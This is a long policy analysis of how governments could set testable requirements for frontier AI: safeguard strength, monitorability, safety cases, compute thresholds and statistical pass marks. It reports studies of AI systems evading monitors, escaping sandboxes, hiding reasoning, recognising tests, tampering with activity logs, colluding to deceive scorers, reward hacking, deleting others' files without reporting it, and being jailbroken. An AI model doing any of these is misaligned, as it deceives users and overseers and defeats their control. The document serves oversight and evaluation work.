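On 12 October 2026 AISI set out the new practices it considered most urgent. It argued that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. It prioritised technical practices and controls that would address those risks. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the agenda as guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation cycles.

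The agenda follows the Prime Minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI based its priorities on three years of testing and research, and invited leading developers to help turn them into best practice.

If AISI is right, a duty to test before release comes too late to prevent any harm that an agent does during training or internal use. A drafter can tie the duty to an earlier event, such as the first internal use of the model or a set point in the training run. The same testing methods work fairly well at these earlier stages, but the developer has to pay for several rounds of testing, and a half-trained model may perform quite differently from the finished one.

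### How strong a safeguard is

AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Every developer would therefore fail a requirement that testers find no way around a model's safeguards. Such a requirement would be useless and might amount to a ban in practice.

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is a better measure. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one, meaning to get it to answer requests that its safeguards should block. This is good evidence that a control exists, since developers who work on safeguards can make them much stronger in a short time.

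The evidence on measurement is weaker. The 40-fold difference applies to certain categories of malicious request, and AISI found that safeguards were more effective on some models than others. The number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the team, since one may already know a trick that another takes three days to find. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can copy and paste it.

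A drafter can still require something definite. For example, a developer might have to show that its safeguards against biological misuse withstood 40 hours (an illustrative figure) of attack by a team with stated qualifications, and repeat the test when a new method of attack becomes public. Meeting this requirement would show that the safeguards resisted that team for that long, which is useful to know but falls well short of showing that they are secure.

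### Monitorability

AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI wants monitoring to catch mistakes and unauthorised actions early enough to trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Monitoring matters more when an agent has more access or its work has higher stakes. But AISI warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Rao, Keller and colleagues (March 2026), writing for NIST, similarly called best practice and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI "nascent".

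AISI interviewed 25 experts from developers, government, non-profit organisations and academia for a study it published in May. Its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things a monitor can examine: the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the text it writes as it works through a task), its actions, and its messages to other agents. AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked on the systems of the time, but identified more than 20 ways they could degrade. The experts disagreed about whether watching actions, with controls that block or reverse suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm.

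By December, test results had begun to show the decline. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in AISI's pre-release model tests. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was about six minutes. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning learn less as the model becomes able to do more without writing anything down. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, although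 they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Since the models were following explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often they would hide their reasoning unprompted.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made. The rate was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

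Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the 45% rate of undetected escape excludes those runs. Counting every run, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time. Both figures are useful, but a developer could lower the 16% by training its model to refuse more often, without making the model any easier to monitor. A monitorability requirement should therefore be based on the rate per attempt, with refusals reported separately.

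Developers have seen the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网科技, and OpenAI recorded a marked drop in its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter their own activity records, but their reasoning stayed transparent during these attempts, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

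#### Applying the tests to monitorability

Methods for measuring how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored have improved. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a metric and three kinds of evaluation. The first changes something in the task and checks whether the chain of thought reveals the effect. The second checks whether it reveals how the model reached its answer, and the third whether it reveals a known property of the outcome, such as a completed secret side task. Monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions. But researchers have had little time to turn such metrics into an agreed method. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, was still calling for work on standards in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

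It is less clear whether a control exists. The same conference paper found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, so letting a model write more could help. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined how developers build models. It used two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic text prediction and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning.

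These findings give developers some ways to increase monitorability, but several of the things that reduce it also make models better. A developer told to restore last year's level of monitorability might therefore have to give up some of this year's progress, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

Outside verification looks achievable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that evaluators verify reports on "opaque serial depth", roughly the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without producing anything readable. The reports would also cover internal prototypes. Evaluators could rely on employee interviews and a whistleblower channel instead of inspecting the secret architecture. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, is piloting another approach with OpenAI, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. *Towards embedded evaluations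 for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that these evaluators test, among other claims, whether monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent operating without authorisation.

On this evidence, a government would struggle to defend a minimum level of monitorability. It could defend a duty to measure. The following wording is illustrative:

> Before any staff outside the research team use a new frontier model, the developer shall run the national AI safety body's monitorability tests on that model and on the developer's previous frontier model, using the same monitor and settings for both. The developer shall send both sets of results to the safety body and explain any result that has worsened.

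The clause specifies one monitor for both models because a better monitor could hide a decline in the model itself. It also addresses a problem AISI raised in May, that developers do not routinely track many of the properties oversight relies on and so could lose some oversight without noticing.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case for a training run has to show that continuing the run is safe enough. OpenAI published initial guidelines for such cases on 28 September 2026, covering technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the operational details. Several senior managers, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case and incident response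 in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a time limit, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers.

A government could require much of this now, with or without a safety case. An assessor can send a test alert, leave it unanswered and see whether training stops. The assessor can also easily check who holds a veto, but it is harder to know whether a manager would use it when a competitor is about to release a model.

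The argument that ties these measures together is harder to judge. OpenAI attributes its doubts about rigour to the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability. Engineers can often use what they know about one aircraft to predict how the next will behave. The Zero Energy results suggest how badly this approach can fail with AI, since one generation of models never succeeded and the next always did. Another weakness is that OpenAI treats monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, while its own researchers expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder.

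Safety engineers have criticised the way AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method back to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and objects that published examples for frontier AI omit much of the established practice. Its main complaint is that most AI safety cases start near deployment and argue, in effect, that testers found nothing wrong. In aerospace, a safety case follows the system from early design to decommissioning, and an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout. The paper also identifies a published argument that used test evidence to claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supported the claim.

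Feakins and colleagues call the likely result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. They discuss criticism from Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence because he thinks writing safety cases makes people reason worse. They reply that a properly made safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and they want to fix the method.

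OpenAI's guidelines address part of the complaint because they apply during training, but they may still be open to another part. Feakins and colleagues argue against separate cases for separate stages because choices made in training affect the risks in deployment. They also object to turning the arguments in a safety case into fixed standards, which is awkward for anyone drafting requirements. The practical answer is probably to specify the duties around the case (when the developer starts it, who may challenge it, and what requires the developer to update it) without prescribing the argument.

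### Sound aims and the probability of catastrophe

No test can yet prove that a model's aims are sound. A model may pass because it respects its limits or because it recognised the test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that developers have used models to debug the systems that evaluate those same models, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own test.

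The July incident shows that even full records may not produce agreement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. An assessor with a checklist won't settle a question that the two organisations most familiar with the case can't resolve.

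The model's own account doesn't help much either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

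A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model appeared to think the situation wasn't real. Developers can't prove that a model's aims are sound, but drafters can use this recommendation to require them to investigate every serious unsanctioned action in testing and to hold the model back from wider use until they have reported what they found.

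Certifying the probability of a catastrophe is further from being feasible. Aviation regulators can work with failure rates because parts stay the same for years and fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and their probability depends on attackers, defenders and other developers as well as on the model. Testing helps only with fairly common failures, because showing that a failure is very rare takes an enormous number of runs. Two honest experts could put the risk from the same model at one in 100 and one in 100,000, and an assessor would have no way to choose between them. Britain also lacks an agreed level of risk to certify against. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the definition of harms and acceptable risks among the country's gaps.

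### Whether to require what nobody can yet show

The argument against requiring the missing proof now, as some people would, is that developers will submit something even if it is meaningless. If a law requires a safety case and reviewers can't tell a good one from a bad one, developers will learn to write persuasive documents, and officials and the public will trust models more than they should. A monitorability requirement could even reduce monitorability. A developer under pressure to show clean reasoning might train the chain of thought until it looked clean, and the monitor would lose its best source of warning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that training the chain of thought can degrade monitorability, though it leaves open whether some methods that do so may still be worth using.

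One argument for setting requirements that developers cannot yet meet is that what they can show depends partly on what governments ask for. Developers spend little on measuring properties that no customer or regulator cares about. A demanding requirement that takes effect in several years would give them a reason to fund the research.

A stronger version of the reply is that missing proof is a reason to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on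 how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that safeguards would have to be in place before each increase in capability.

Which side is right depends largely on what happens to a developer that cannot comply. If it may submit its best attempt and continue, the warning about false assurance is persuasive, and the government would do better to require measurements and publish them. If it must stop, the requirement doesn't mislead anyone, but it is a moratorium for as long as the proof is impossible. That may be the right policy for some models, in which case ministers should adopt it openly, with a stated scope and a way of deciding when it ends. A safety body that presents a moratorium as a technical condition will come under pressure to accept weak proof the first time an important model is awaiting approval.

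## Setting thresholds and pass marks

A drafter who has found a feasible requirement still has to choose a threshold for who is covered and a pass mark for the result. A dangerous model may go untested if the threshold is wrong, or pass the test if the pass mark is wrong.

### Thresholds based on compute, revenue and capability

The EU and California both begin with a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher. Developers often estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion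 tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations by this estimate, just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

Compute is a very practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, so nobody has to wait for a test result to learn whether the rule applies. But it measures effort, which is becoming less closely linked to danger. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one and get much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. It can also run a model for longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Training methods are improving too. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and a model that had it could fall below the European threshold.

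As a fixed compute threshold ages, it catches more models that are no longer near the frontier and misses some efficient ones that are. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, above 10²⁵ operations, and much smaller models now outperform it. The AI Act has a partial remedy for each problem. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are equivalent.

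A revenue threshold measures whether a company can afford to comply. SB 53 places its heavier duties on frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Revenue alone would also cover a supermarket chain that had trained a harmless stock-control model, so California combines it with the compute threshold. But a laboratory funded by investors, with few sales so far, would still fall outside the heavier duties, however dangerous its model.

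A capability threshold comes closest to targeting the danger itself. A rule might apply, for example, to any model that can break into a defended network without human help. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it, so developers of harmless models bear some of the expense too. The threshold is also only as reliable as the test. If the evaluators use poor tools, a dangerous model scores too low for the rule to cover it, and if a harmless model cheats its way to a high score, the rule may cover it by mistake. Developers also can't count on approaching the limit gradually, since results on AISI's Zero Energy range went from total failure to consistent success in one generation of models. Secrecy can add to the difficulty, as the US government keeps one of its thresholds classified.

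The best arrangement is probably a compute threshold that is simple to check and triggers a capability test, with the heavy duties depending on the test result. The threshold can then be set low, because a model included by mistake would only have to be tested. The safety body also needs a way to bring in a model that falls below the threshold but has alarming results elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of a pass mark

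Suppose a government wants to buy only AI agents that cheat in fewer than 1% of their tasks. An evaluator runs an agent 100 times and sees no cheating. The agent could still be over the limit, because one that cheats 2% of the time would show no cheating in about 13% of such tests.

The general calculation is short. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. Any higher failure rate would make the record less likely still. Solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

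*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 100 clean runs the bound is about 3%. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. AISI's hacking challenge in July had 122 runs, so even if every run had been clean, it could have shown only a rate below about 2.4%.

A pass mark of "no failures in 299 runs" protects the buyer fairly well but is harsh on developers. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.8% meets the 1% requirement, yet it would pass only about 9% of the time. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

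A fairer test is larger and allows some failures. The table shows how often agents with different failure rates would pass under three test designs. Under each design, an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Test | True rate 1% | True rate 0.8% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 runs, no failures allowed | 5% | 9% | 22% | 74% |
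| 2,000 runs, up to 12 failures | 4% | 19% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 15,000 runs, up to 129 failures | 4% | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Distinguishing a rate of 0.8% from one of 1% takes about 15,000 runs because the two are close. A safety body would rarely want to pay for that many when each run is a long agent task. The middle design is more realistic, provided developers know that, because the test is smaller, they must aim for about 0.5% rather than just under 1% to be reasonably sure of passing.

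The rule on repeat attempts matters as much as the number of runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test once. If its developer can run the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 40%. Developers should therefore have to report every attempt, and should be allowed to retest only after a real change to the system.

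### How many attempts an attacker gets

For misuse, a requirement based on the failure rate per attempt can be misleading, because attackers try again. If a model just meets a 99.9% pass mark, its safeguards fail to block 0.1% of requests for dangerous help. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Measured rates are often higher than that. The security company Gray Swan runs its own tests of frontier models and publishes the results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that an attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed at 2.9%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 25% in ten independent attempts and about 77% in fifty. In the company's public competition of November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. At that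 rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts would be about 95%.

A drafter can limit the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If the provider suspends an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 1% chance of succeeding before losing the account. The attacker may open new accounts, so the requirement would also have to cover identity checks. None of this works for an open-weight model, which anyone can attack in private for as long as they like.

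Real attacks in the same competition departed far from the formula. Gray Swan counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so practically all of them should have succeeded if every attempt had the same chance of success, but only 1,179 did. Many people probably tried a few times and left, but skill must also matter a great deal, and somebody who finds a method that works can use it repeatedly. An average over all attackers therefore understates what the best ones can do. A pass mark for safeguards should specify who is attacking and for how long, as well as how often they may succeed.

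### Cheating rates in real agents

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by passing the check on their work without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. One agent, asked to free space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

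Cheating rates varied widely among the 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and the older Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

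A pass mark of 25% would be easy to apply to most of these, but a stricter one is harder to apply because the measured rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has a measured rate of 4.1%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about the precision one would expect from 140 independent runs. With a pass mark of 5%, it would pass if the requirement applied to the measured rate and fail if it applied to the upper end of the interval. The drafter has to choose between these readings in advance, and for a serious harm the upper end is the better choice. Using the measured rate lets some models pass by chance even though their true rate is above the pass mark. Using the upper end can fail a model only because its test was small, but that gives the developer a reason to fund a larger one.

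An average can also hide a high rate of cheating in one scenario. Gray Swan's figure is the mean over its 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. If that one scenario involved deleting other people's files, the difference would matter a lot to a department with shared storage. A requirement can set one limit for the mean and another for the worst scenario, but with only a handful of runs per scenario, the second limit can catch only very high rates of cheating.

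### Why real tests break the assumptions

The formulas above assume that every run is independent and that the test resembles real use. AI agents can undermine both assumptions.

#### Runs that influence one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which seeing a teammate's cheat was often enough to make an agent cheat, even when the cheat was labelled as rejected by a reviewer. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Runs in which agents share a message board or a store of past work are therefore not independent, and an evaluator who counts them has a sample of only a few groups, however many runs there are.

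Statisticians can estimate how much information is lost when runs are correlated. For example, 300 runs in 30 groups of ten, with an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between members of a group, carry about as much information as 55 independent runs. If no run failed, the data would support an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% the simple formula gives.

Evaluators also cannot assume that separate agents stay separate. Faisal describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test in July, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In the same month, AISI's agents left behind accounts and files that later runs could reuse. Each run therefore needs a fresh environment, checked for leftover files and messages, for statistical reasons as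 well as security.

#### Scores that come from cheating

Cheating can make a model fail a test of dangerous capability, where a low score passes, by making it look more capable than it is. It can also make a model pass a test of useful or safe work, where a high score passes, by making it look better than it is.

AISI found that all five models it examined had cheated on cyber tasks, and other research has also found cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it. They passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Under a requirement that allowed a score of no more than 30%, the average model would fail if passes that involved cheating were counted, but would comply if they were excluded.

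The lower figure may not be the right one to use. A model that looked up the answer might have solved the task without it, and some of the cheating, such as probing the evaluator's infrastructure, itself requires hacking skill. For a capability limit, a cautious drafter would have the evaluator close the loophole and rerun the task, and count the original pass as a warning until then.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's study, the sternest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some passes by cheating, and four cheated more under some instructions than without them. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards the test infrastructure, where an evaluator might not think to look.

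Cheating is also difficult to detect. Earlier audits had put it at a few per cent or less, and NIST estimated that it occurred in 0.3% of the logs from one well-known benchmark. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. This method reliably counts the use of planted loopholes but misses agents that find other ones. NIST has called for evaluators to standardise ways of finding and preventing cheating, because more capable models may also become better at cheating.

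Even a good detector's errors limit what a test can prove. If an AI judge wrongly reports cheating in 1% of honest runs, an agent that never cheats would fail the 299-run test about 95% of the time. If the judge instead misses half of all cheating, 299 runs with no reported cheating support an upper bound of about 2% on the cheating rate. A pass mark below the judge's false-positive rate means very little unless people review the flagged runs.

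#### Unclear rules

Some apparent cheating comes from a vague task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability" to play chess and left a chess program within its reach. The model used the program in all 20 runs. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model didn't use the program in any of five runs. Five runs without a failure can only show that the failure rate is below about 45%, so this result doesn't establish that the model had stopped. But the change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is far too large to be chance. A requirement should define failure alongside the pass mark, because two evaluators with different definitions could report almost opposite results.

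#### Models that recognise a test

Extra runs don't help if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In nearly every run of one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. Ten thousand clean runs of this kind would show very precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test, but not how it behaves otherwise.

Safety bodies can usefully compare test results with records of ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them. Another 2% or so involved agents seriously misrepresenting their success. The sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because a test built to expose cheating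 gives agents more chances to cheat than most ordinary work does. A safety body can still use such records to check whether models that pass its test go on to behave well. If they don't, the test needs replacing, even if its pass mark is precise.

#### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, by improving its instructions, giving it better tools or letting it think for longer. It matters most when a low score counts as a pass, because shortcuts by the evaluator then make the model more likely to pass. More runs with a poor set-up only make the evaluator more confident in a score that is too low. A requirement with a capability limit should therefore set a minimum effort for elicitation and have someone other than the developer judge whether the evaluator met it.

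### Official advice on designing tests

The most detailed shared advice is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document finished in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes. It covers tests graded by a program or another AI model. It describes how to produce a sound score but sets no pass mark, because the members left the interpretation of results out of scope.

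The document's central advice on elicitation is to keep the data for tuning a test separate from the data for the final result. An evaluator who adjusts the instructions until a model does well on certain questions will overestimate how well it does on others. The document suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score, though it calls these shares a rule of thumb and allows different ones for large sets.

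This makes small benchmarks nearly useless for a pass mark. A set of 100 questions might leave 25 for the final score. A model that answers five of those correctly scores 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 41%. Running each question several times, as the network also recommends, shows how much the model's answers vary but doesn't make up for having only 25 questions. The network therefore advises evaluators to do a power analysis beforehand, to calculate how many questions they need to detect a difference of a given size.

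Several other recommendations could go straight into a requirement. Evaluators should report confidence intervals, record whether safeguards were on, and keep full logs of the model's work and of any AI judge's decisions. They should check a sample of the judge's decisions against human ones. They should use averages to describe typical performance but consider worst-case figures when assessing risk. They should report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, bearing in mind that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The network warns that a badly configured copy of a model can perform below its real level. Evaluators can detect this by comparing early results with published ones.

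The document describes preregistration as best practice: the evaluator writes down the planned experiments and has them approved before receiving the model. Preregistration is essential for a pass mark because officials who choose the number after seeing the scores can decide which companies fail.

Small evaluators may not be able to afford all this. The AI Security Institute summarises advice from INESIA, the French member of the network, that evaluators should start with the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. Light tests come first, and longer ones follow if there is something to pursue. If a model cheats in 30 of the first 50 runs of a 2,000-run test, it has already failed a 1% limit, so the remaining runs are unnecessary. The institute also reports Canadian advice that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test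 questions about biological weapons. Keeping questions private also stops developers from training on them.

A pass mark that took account of these problems might read as follows. The wording and figures are illustrative.

> The evaluator shall run the agent once in each of 2,000 scenarios drawn at random from the safety body's private set, using a new environment for each run. The agent shall not cheat, as defined in the annex, in more than 12 runs. Two people shall review every run that the automatic judge flags and 200 runs that it does not flag. The evaluator shall report all runs, including those from earlier attempts at this test.

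Few evaluators could do this today. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios, and writing a realistic scenario for an agent takes far longer than writing a question. A safety body that wants to certify a rate below 1% would first have to build a test that can measure it. Until then, it would do better to set a looser limit that existing tests can check.

### Pass marks for uplift

Sample sizes are more limited in uplift studies because each data point is a person. Official advice on these studies is also less settled. The network left them out of its document and referred readers to guidance from the research organisation RAND. In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026) is a first draft, which CAISSI released for comment in November.

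A pass mark such as "The study shall find no statistically significant uplift" can reward developers for running studies too small to detect uplift. Suppose 20% of novices complete a dangerous task without AI and 40% complete it with AI. A study with 20 people in each group would miss this doubling about seven times in ten. The evaluator needs about 80 people per group to detect it 80% of the time.

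A safer rule sets the largest uplift the government will accept and requires the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If the limit were five times the odds, the models in AISI's virus-recovery study would fail because the interval reached 7.9, even though the central estimate was 4.7. A developer that thought the result unfair could pay for a larger study to narrow the interval, whereas the first rule would give it an incentive to pay for a smaller one.

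### China's numerical standard

China has gone further than most governments in writing numbers into a standard. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect in November 2025 and applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The standard is only recommended, but according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, in practice it becomes mandatory when regulators use it to assess services.

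The standard lists 31 types of risk in a service's training data or output. They include incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list does not mention help with hacking or biological weapons. At least 90% of a model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The table shows the main pass marks and what the samples can establish. The numbers of questions in the answer and refusal tests come from Tech Jack Solutions.

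| Check | Sample | Pass mark | If a service only just passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | The true rate could be as low as about 88% |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | The true rate could be as low as about 92% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable | The true rate is probably within a percentage point of 96% |
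| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | Sampling error is tiny; the software's own errors matter more |

These samples are large enough for their pass marks. A service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would pass the test only about 3% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%, a service would need about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. The Chinese rule requires fewer, so a service slightly below 90% can pass. The sample of 300 refusals could support a much stricter mark than 95%, because 300 correct refusals out of 300 would show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

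The 10% sample for the software check is an inefficient way to gain precision. The accuracy of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many items it contains, and hardly at all on their share of the data. For a set of a billion items, checking 100 million is only slightly more accurate than checking a well-chosen 100,000. A small percentage can also be a large number of items. If 2% of a billion items are unacceptable, a developer can pass both checks and still train a model on 20 million of them.

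The greater weakness is that the 90% mark applies to all types of risk together. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other risks. If a 2,000-question bank had only 50 questions in each of four categories, and the test sample had the same proportions, a service could fail every question in those four categories and still score 90%. The minimum numbers are also too small for a separate pass mark in each category. If a service answers all 50 questions in a category acceptably, a tester can conclude only that its failure rate there is below about 6%. With 20 questions, the limit is about 14%.

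The 90% figure applies to a bank of questions that, according to the standard, can make the model produce risky outputs. Most people ask nothing of the kind, so users should find fewer than one answer in ten unacceptable, but nobody can calculate the actual rate from the test score. Nor can anyone use the score to calculate how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker will look for the questions that work.

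Two features of the standard would be worth copying elsewhere. Developers have to update the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model to pass one fixed test. Besides the 500 questions that a model should refuse, they must also keep at least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects such as history, religion, gender and health. Without these, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for safety.

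## Checking that a developer meets a requirement

Suppose a developer reports that its agent cheated in 10 of 2,000 test runs, when the limit is 12. The report would look the same if the developer had tested an earlier version of the agent or left out a first attempt with 30 failures. A government can accept the developer's word, review its records, run its own tests on the model, or rely on an outside auditor with access to the developer's private information.

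### Self-attestation

A developer that attests to its own compliance can examine anything it likes, but outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. Anthropic's published account of how it meets its voluntary commitments lists consultations with experts, external evaluations by AISI, the US centre and METR, and tests of its usage policies. A reader could ask those three organisations to confirm that their evaluations took place, but the list alone doesn't include the evaluators' findings or what Anthropic changed.

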